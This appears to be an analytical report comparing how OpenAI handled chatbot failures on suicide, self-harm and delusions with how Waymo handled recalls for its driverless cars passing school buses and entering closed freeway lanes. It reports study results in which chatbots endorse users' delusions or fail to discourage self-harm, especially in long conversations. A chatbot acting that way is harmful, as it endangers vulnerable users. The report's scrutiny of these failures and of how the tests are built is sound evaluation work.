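| August 2026 | OpenAI introduced ChatGPT for Teens | The Raine lawsuit, a year earlier |
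| 14 October 2026 | Eight states sued OpenAI | The Raine lawsuit, almost 14 months earlier |

OpenAI had trained its models not to give self-harm instructions since early 2023, so it knew of that danger more than two and a half years before the October 2025 update. It may not have known how often the training failed, but it had the conversations on its servers, and by August 2025 it was using software to block answers that broke its rules. It could have searched for failures without waiting for a bereaved family to sue, although a thorough search would have raised privacy concerns.

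Changes came faster after the Raine lawsuit. On 2 September, OpenAI promised parental controls within a month in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025), and the model update came 38 days after the admission about long conversations. Seven more lawsuits, filed in California that November, made claims ranging from wrongful death to negligence, according to MLex's *Artificial Intelligence*, a legal news page.

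### How OpenAI measured the October 2025 update

OpenAI reported an estimate of the change in poor answers during real use, clinicians' comparisons of answers to difficult messages, and results from automated tests on more than 1,000 conversations for each topic.

| Subject | Poor answers in real use, compared with August's GPT-5 | Poor answers found by clinicians, compared with GPT-4o | Acceptable answers in automated tests, August and October GPT-5 |
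|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis and mania | 65% fewer | 39% fewer | 27% and 92% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 65% fewer | 52% fewer | 77% and 91% |
| Emotional dependence on ChatGPT | About 80% fewer | 42% fewer | 50% and 97% |

The clinicians were psychiatrists and psychologists working with OpenAI, and they reviewed more than 1,800 answers. They agreed with one another 71–77% of the time, so no model could have satisfied all of them on every answer. Language models graded the automated tests. According to OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the company built those tests around cases where its existing models did not yet give ideal answers.

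That choice is sensible for finding weaknesses, but it exaggerates progress. Suppose an old and a new model each answer badly in 1,000 of 10,000 conversations, and their failures are unrelated. On a test made from the old model's 1,000 failures, the old model would score 0%. The new model would fail about 100 of them and score 90%, although it is no better overall. This effect probably doesn't explain all of OpenAI's gain from 27% to 92%, since the clinicians also found an improvement, though a much smaller one.

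Scores on hard cases don't give a real-world failure rate, as OpenAI warned. The October model failed 9% of the cases in the automated suicide and self-harm test. If such hard cases make up 1% of real conversations on the subject, and the model fails 0.1% of the rest, its overall failure rate is about 0.2%. If hard cases make up 20%, the rate is about 1.9%.

The estimates from real use avoid this problem, but OpenAI reported only how much the rate of poor answers fell, not the rate itself. A 65% reduction could mean a fall from 10% to 3.5% or from 1% to 0.35%. If 1.2 million people a week had one conversation each, the first would leave 42,000 poor answers a week and the second 4,200. OpenAI also judged these answers by its own definition of a good response.

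The claims about long conversations are even harder to interpret. In October 2025, OpenAI said that its latest models were more than 95% reliable in a set of difficult long conversations. Seven months later, OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) reported that safe responses in long conversations about suicide and self-harm had improved by 50%. A score can rise by 50% only if it starts at two-thirds or lower, so the later test was evidently much harder. OpenAI published neither the starting score nor the final one. It called recognizing slowly emerging risk a "long-term challenge", which fits the evidence better than the 95% figure.

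### Replaying conversations that went wrong

Outside researchers have since tested newer models on real conversations. *DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) used chats from 18 people who reported psychological harm, such as delusions, from using chatbots, mainly GPT-4o. Each model received a conversation up to one of the user's messages and wrote the next reply. Another model then checked the reply for 16 behaviours, including endorsing a delusion and discouraging self-harm.

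OpenAI's models got worse before they got much better. Delusional behaviour appeared in 32% of GPT-4 Turbo's replies, 50% of GPT-4o's and 16% of GPT-5.4's. GPT-5.4 discouraged harm in 63% of the relevant replies, up from 13% for GPT-4 Turbo, but still did not do so in more than a third of them.

The original replies in these chats, most of them written by GPT-4o, showed delusional behaviour 86% of the time. When GPT-4o answered the same messages again, the rate was 50%. Part of the drop is probably because the researchers picked conversations that had gone badly. The same selection effect makes OpenAI's automated scores hard to interpret. ChatGPT's memory and hidden instructions, which the replay left out, may also have made the original replies worse.

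Chatbots still did worse in long conversations. When Moore and colleagues added 350 earlier messages, the share of replies that failed to discourage a suicidal user from self-harm rose from 30.0% to 41.1%. Longer histories also produced more delusional replies, even after the researchers controlled for how often the chatbot had already given such replies. Testing a model with one message, or even 20, therefore makes it look safer than it is for the people who use it most.

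Other companies' models varied widely. One version of xAI's Grok 4.20 showed delusional behaviour in about 70% of its replies, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro in 64%. A small Qwen model from Alibaba rarely endorsed delusions but discouraged harm in only 5% of the relevant replies. Newer, larger and more deliberate models were not reliably better, so GPT-5.4's gains are more likely to come from OpenAI's work on this particular problem than from general progress.

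The study covers only 18 people, OpenAI and Google helped fund it, and its automated judge agreed with human labels about 78% of the time. It also tested models through the developer API, where they may behave differently than in the ChatGPT app. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026) ran 56 conversations with GPT-4o and GPT-5 in both the API and the app, and found large differences between the two settings. In the app, GPT-5 encouraged delusions less than GPT-4o did, which is independent evidence that ordinary users benefited from the newer model.

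### Recognising a crisis without doing enough about it

*DistressBench* (Rein, Oathout and colleagues, 2026) tested 25 models on 718 conversations about suicide and self-harm. Clinicians wrote the users' messages and the criteria for a good final reply in each conversation, giving more weight to the most important criteria. The median model met 71% of the weighted criteria, and the best, Meta's Muse Spark 1.2, met 88%.

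Most models avoided saying anything harmful but were less good at helping. The median model met 94.5% of the criteria for avoiding harmful content and only 46% of those for calming the situation. In 35% of the conversations in which a model fully recognised the crisis, it left out at least one step the clinicians wanted, such as naming a suitable crisis service. These omissions were usually partial, since 94.5% of the 200 such conversations that the researchers read directed the user to some kind of human help.

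Models scored about as well when users expressed only vague distress (about 72%) as when users named a method or target (71%). The exception was Llama 4 Maverick, an older Meta model, which met only 20% of the criteria for recognising a crisis. But no user in this test sent more than five messages, and a clinician writing a few lines for a test may leave clearer hints than a real person who is trying to hide how bad things are.

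Scores were lower for conversations with several messages (68.5%) than for single messages (74.2%). The longer conversations may have been harder, so this gap is weaker evidence than the DelusionEval result.

The study also suggests that having models judge one another's answers won't solve the feedback problem by itself. Rein and colleagues showed models one of their own deficient replies next to a clinician's reply, without saying what was missing. The models chose the clinician's reply only 10% of the time. When given the criterion, they could usually pick the reply that met it. An automated grader therefore needs criteria from clinicians, or it may miss the same omissions as the model it is grading.

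### Newer versions that did worse

Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored 71.6% on DistressBench, up from Fable 5's 69.4%, but only because it answered more often. Fable 5 had often returned no text, which counted as zero. In the 668 conversations that both versions answered, Fable 5 scored 74.9% and Fable 5.1 scored 72.6%, a small but statistically significant decline.

The blank replies were a poorly targeted form of suppression. Fable 5 returned nothing in 34% of conversations with an increasingly agitated user, but in only 0.8% of those about planning a suicide. A filter was apparently reacting to hostility rather than danger. Rein and colleagues could not tell whether Anthropic or an intermediary ran the filter, and people using Anthropic's own app may never have encountered it. A safety test that counts every refusal as a success would have passed these blank replies.

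Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 also scored lower than version 1.2 (84.9% compared with 88.4%), but this may not be a real regression. Version 1.2 wrote unusually long replies, which have more chances to meet a scoring criterion, and version 1.3 scored slightly higher after an adjustment for length. A shorter reply might well be better for someone in distress.

These scores measure whether a reply contains what clinicians asked for, and the study found only weak evidence that higher-scoring replies are ones clinicians would send. Neither DelusionEval nor DistressBench included the GPT-6 models that OpenAI has released since September 2026.

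### The states' lawsuits and OpenAI's reply

The eight states that sued OpenAI in October 2026 mainly allege that it told the public ChatGPT was safe when it was not, according to Bernard and Hendrix's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026). They also allege that the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence, and that OpenAI did too little to find out which users were children. Tech Justice Law and its partners, which had already brought a dozen private suits, filed four more the same day. Florida and a Canadian mother whose daughter died by suicide had each sued in June, according to Law360's *OpenAI Hit With Another Suit Claiming ChatGPT Aided Suicide*.

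OpenAI replied that it had built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and that no system can be perfect, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). Its protections include parental controls, reminders to take breaks, and ChatGPT for Teens. The company also said that nearly nine in ten teenage users use ChatGPT for learning, information or getting things done, and that teenagers spend less than 15 minutes a day on it on average (Levy, 2026, *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*).

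Those figures are reassuring about most teenagers but not about those in danger. If 99% of teenagers used ChatGPT for 12 minutes a day and 1% used it for five hours, the average would still be just under 15 minutes. The 1% would be having the long conversations in which the safeguards are weakest.

OpenAI has better evidence in its favour. Its clinicians found 39–52% fewer poor answers than with GPT-4o, and both outside studies that compared its older and newer models found large improvements. By the standard used for the other failures, this is a partial reduction, not yet a repair. Better answers in 2026 also don't rebut the states' main claim, which is that ChatGPT was less safe in earlier years than OpenAI told parents it was. That claim depends partly on what the company's staff knew at the time, and the states can use the lawsuits to demand internal records that outside researchers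 have never seen.

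## Driverless cars: a comparison with compulsory reporting

Driverless-car companies in the United States must routinely send some of their internal records to the government, whereas states may need a lawsuit to see OpenAI's. Car companies must report crashes, and a company that finds a safety defect must file a recall that describes the defect, its history and the remedy.

Waymo, the driverless taxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, has technical advantages too. Its cars record their own driving, so engineers can study a failure without relying on a passenger's account. Waymo also owns every car and can update them all within days, whereas most British police forces apparently kept searching with biased software after a better algorithm existed. Feedback should therefore be at least as likely to fix rare failures at Waymo as anywhere else.

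### Stopped school buses

American drivers generally have to stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing or its stop arm out, because children may be crossing the road. In autumn 2025, Waymo's cars repeatedly slowed or stopped for such buses and then drove past them.

Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) attributes the failure to a software release dated 20 August. The software already had a feature that keeps cars from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. The release changed how it predicted other road users' movements, so the software sometimes classed a car waiting for a school bus as blocking the bus, and moved the car on. By this account, the failure was a regression, because the update made an existing feature malfunction.

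Most of the fleet got the release in mid-September, and Waymo's monitoring detected the first known case on 22 September. The discovery formula predicts such speed for a heavily used system, and the fleet was covering about two million miles a week. Engineers found the cause in October. On 30 October, a company safety committee approved an urgent update, and Waymo installed it on all 3,067 affected cars between 5 and 17 November. The last installation came eight weeks after the first known case.

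A news report prompted the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator, to open an inquiry on 17 October. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) describes a car in Atlanta that drove around a bus while children were getting off, and lists no reports from the manufacturer. There had been no crash to report. When a Waymo car struck a child near a school in January 2026, the company told NHTSA the same day and filed the required report five days later.

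The Atlanta incident also led the school district in Austin, Texas, to check the footage from its own buses, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo to file voluntary software recall*. This gave the public a count of failures that did not come from Waymo. The table combines figures from FOX 7 Austin, a letter from the district to Waymo (Austin ISD, 2025), and *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* (Ekbatani, 2026).

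| Period | Violations added to Austin's count | State of the software |
|---|---|---|
| August to 5 November 2025 | 14 | Faulty release on most cars from mid-September |
| 5 to 20 November | 5 | Update on every car by 17 November |
| 20 November to early December | 1 | Updated |
| Early December to mid-January 2026 | 4 | Updated; recall filed on 10 December |

The Washington Times (2025) reported in December that at least three of these violations happened after Waymo had finished the update, and the January total suggests that about seven did. Allowing for about three weeks of school holidays, that is slightly more than one per school week, about the same rate as before the update. The update does not appear to have fixed the problem, although with so few violations, a real improvement, perhaps even by half, could have gone undetected.

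Waymo's explanation may also be incomplete. Atlanta's schools had recorded nine violations since May 2025, according to Education Week (2026). If any predate the August release, that release can't have caused them.

At least one later violation had a different cause, a remote worker's mistake, which the update could not have prevented. On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin stopped for a school bus and sent a worker in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The worker answered "No", and the car drove past while the stop arms were still out, according to *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report by the NTSB, the federal accident investigator. Two days later, another Waymo car passed a bus on a route for children with special needs.

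### Whether the bus failure is repaired

On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a new inquiry into whether the 2025 update had worked. Most of the incidents the agency had identified happened after Waymo said the update was on every car, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026).

The higher count after the update doesn't show that the update failed, because it covers a much longer period. Suppose Waymo's cars illegally passed 20 buses in the two months before the update and 30 in the nine school months after it. Most of the incidents would have come after the update, but the monthly rate would have fallen by two-thirds. The real numbers are confidential, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026), so outsiders can't calculate the real rates.

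Waymo says it has made significant improvements and has received no traffic tickets since March 2026. If so, the failure has probably become rarer, since the cars must have met many school buses in the spring and autumn terms. But a car can illegally pass a bus without getting a ticket. In its 2025 recall report, Waymo counted 12 tickets related to the failure across all its cities, while Austin alone had documented 19 violations by 20 November.

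Waymo took eight weeks to install a change, but more than 14 months after the first known case, no published test shows that the failure has been fixed, so the time to fix is still unknown.

### Closed freeway lanes

Waymo's second rare failure put road workers at risk. On 11 and 19 April 2026, six of its cars in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs into freeway construction zones. The company restricted freeway driving until it had better arrangements for planned closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones marking a closed lane. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) explains that the software had failed to recognise the construction zone, had given too much priority to avoiding other hazards, or both.

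Waymo stopped freeway service the next day. It began installing new software on 16 June and resuming service on 25 June. The update was meant to help the car recognise construction zones, give them more weight and slow down when it might be in one. Waymo also made it easier for remote workers to help a car that had entered a closure, although remote help had already failed with the bus in Austin.

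The failure either recurred or had never stopped. Waymo's cars had eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026). In one case, three cars entered an active closure near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. Another car tried to get past highway patrol vehicles that were deliberately slowing traffic.

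The 11 incidents happened over 40 days, compared with 13 over 38 days in the spring. The fleet had grown since then, so the rate per car may have fallen somewhat, but the incidents come in clusters. Every car runs much the same software, so if one car misreads a closure, the next few probably will too. A month's total can therefore depend on whether the cars encounter one or two such closures, and a low total may not mean the problem has been fixed.

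California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways starting 11 November. It cited "recurring incursions" despite the corrective actions taken after the May incidents, according to KQED's *'Hazard to Public Safety'*. Waymo then suspended freeway rides everywhere else, for the second time that year.

On 19 November, Waymo filed two recalls, each covering 4,488 cars. One concerned intersections where a police officer or other emergency worker directs traffic. It followed a collision involving a car that had obeyed an officer's signal before something briefly blocked the officer from view. Waymo had finished installing the update for this problem on 6 November. The other recall concerned closed freeway lanes, and Waymo was still working on a remedy, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual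 Traffic Control* (2026). In early December, nearly eight months after the first Phoenix incident, the only dependable protection was to keep the cars off freeways.

### What a recall forces a company to do

A software recall can be mostly a record of a change already made. The school bus recall came 23 days after Waymo had updated the last car, and the recall about directed traffic came 13 days after its update, so neither filing led to the software change it described.

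The record is still useful because the 2025 report gave a cause, a list of affected cars and a date by which the failure should have stopped, so NHTSA could check for later incidents. AI companies rarely publish anything as specific about a chatbot or a speech recogniser. But the report mentions "successful validation" of the update without giving results, and NHTSA did not open its inquiry into the update until almost a year after Austin warned that the failure was continuing.

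A company can also file a recall before it has a repair. In May 2026, Waymo recalled cars that might slow down but not stop for a flooded lane on a fast road. It had already restricted driving in bad weather and updated its maps. Like the freeway pauses, these limits suppress the failure without repairing it. NHTSA required Waymo to file a further report once it had a permanent remedy.

In June, Waymo itself decided when the repair was good enough. California's order is stricter. The DMV will lift it only when Waymo shows that its driverless cars can reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards, according to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. Until then, Waymo loses freeway business in California.

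### A good average with a gap in it

Waymo's overall record is very good. According to the company's own figures, reported by Potter, its cars have had 82% fewer injury crashes and 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers over the miles the cars drove with no one at the wheel.

A large overall reduction in injury crashes is compatible with an unrepaired failure because a rare failure causes very few of those crashes. Suppose human drivers would have 1,000 injury crashes over some distance and Waymo's cars have 180, including one that happens when a car passes a school bus. If engineers repair the bus failure completely, the reduction goes from 82% to 82.1%. If they instead prevent 20 other crashes while bus crashes rise from one to three, the reduction goes to 83.8%. A company that tracked only the overall reduction would prefer the second result.

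Waymo reported no collisions from the school bus violations that led to a 2025 recall or from the incidents in closed freeway lanes, so these events don't add to a crash count, however close a child or worker was to the car. A crash record also can't show how dangerous such near misses are until one leads to a crash.

The average still matters when deciding what to do about the gap. In November 2025, Austin's school district demanded that Waymo stop driving from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m. If passengers had switched to cars with human drivers, injury crashes might well have increased. Human drivers also pass school buses. On 12 January, five other vehicles passed the same bus as the Waymo car, four of them before it did. Nobody has published figures comparing how often Waymo's cars and human drivers do this, although Waymo's safety board looked at human rates before deciding on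 the recall.

Suspending service during bus hours may therefore have been the wrong remedy, but Waymo had narrower options. It could have routed cars away from known bus stops at those times, or required a second remote worker to confirm that a bus had switched off its signals. Either measure would probably have added some time to each trip but had few other drawbacks.

### Waymo's method and the objections to it

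Waymo's filings describe a process that most of the companies behind the other failures lack or have never shown. Staff monitor the fleet for unusual events, and engineers look for the cause when a type of event becomes more common. One committee can restrict driving or approve an urgent update, and a separate safety board decides on recalls. Waymo releases new software to the fleet in stages. It also tested its software on the Austin district's own buses in December 2025. Waymo called this work "continuous improvement" in a statement quoted in Campus Safety's *Waymo Issues Recall After Self-Driving Cars Pass Stopped School Buses*. It described the freeway events as "largely isolated incidents".

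The Austin district objected that children were exposed to the failure while Waymo improved its software. Five of the 19 violations it had counted came after a letter of 5 November in which, according to the district, Waymo gave assurances that software updates were in place. In one of those five, a student who had just crossed in front of the car was still in the road. The district called the updates "clearly not working as intended nor as quickly as required". It repeated its demand for a halt in January, after the violation at 7:55 a.m. on the 12th.

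Waymo was evidently willing to stop freeway rides but not school-hour rides. One likely reason is that a car can usually reach its destination on ordinary streets, while the hours when Austin wanted rides stopped include both rush hours. The DMV's objection is harder to answer, because Waymo paused freeway service in May, updated every car, and had the same kind of failure again by October.

### The delays that remain

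In the school bus case, Waymo noticed the failure within days of deploying the release widely, found a cause within about six weeks and installed a change in 12 days. Those steps can take years elsewhere. The delay came from treating one cause as the only one. A car can pass a school bus because of a wrong prediction or a wrong answer from a remote worker, and it can enter a closed lane because it misses a sign, misreads a row of cones or swerves away from something else. Engineers have recordings of past incidents, but construction crews lay out each site differently, so a change that handles all 13 of the spring incidents may not handle the next one.

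Proving that a repair works also takes time, which faster updates don't reduce. Suppose a car wrongly enters one in every 1,000 closures it meets. To be 95% confident that new software has cut this to less than one in 10,000, engineers would need about 30,000 closures without an error. Simulation can supply many of them, if the simulated sites resemble real ones. Waymo is also testing on freeways with specialists behind the wheel, which is safer than testing with empty cars but covers fewer miles. In June, Waymo began restoring driverless freeway service nine days after it started installing the update, which is too soon to learn much from real roads about a failure this rare.

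Knowing how many stopped buses Waymo's cars meet each month, and how many they pass illegally, would settle most of the argument about school buses. The company's recordings should contain both figures, except for any buses the software fails to recognise, and the cameras on the buses could help check for those.
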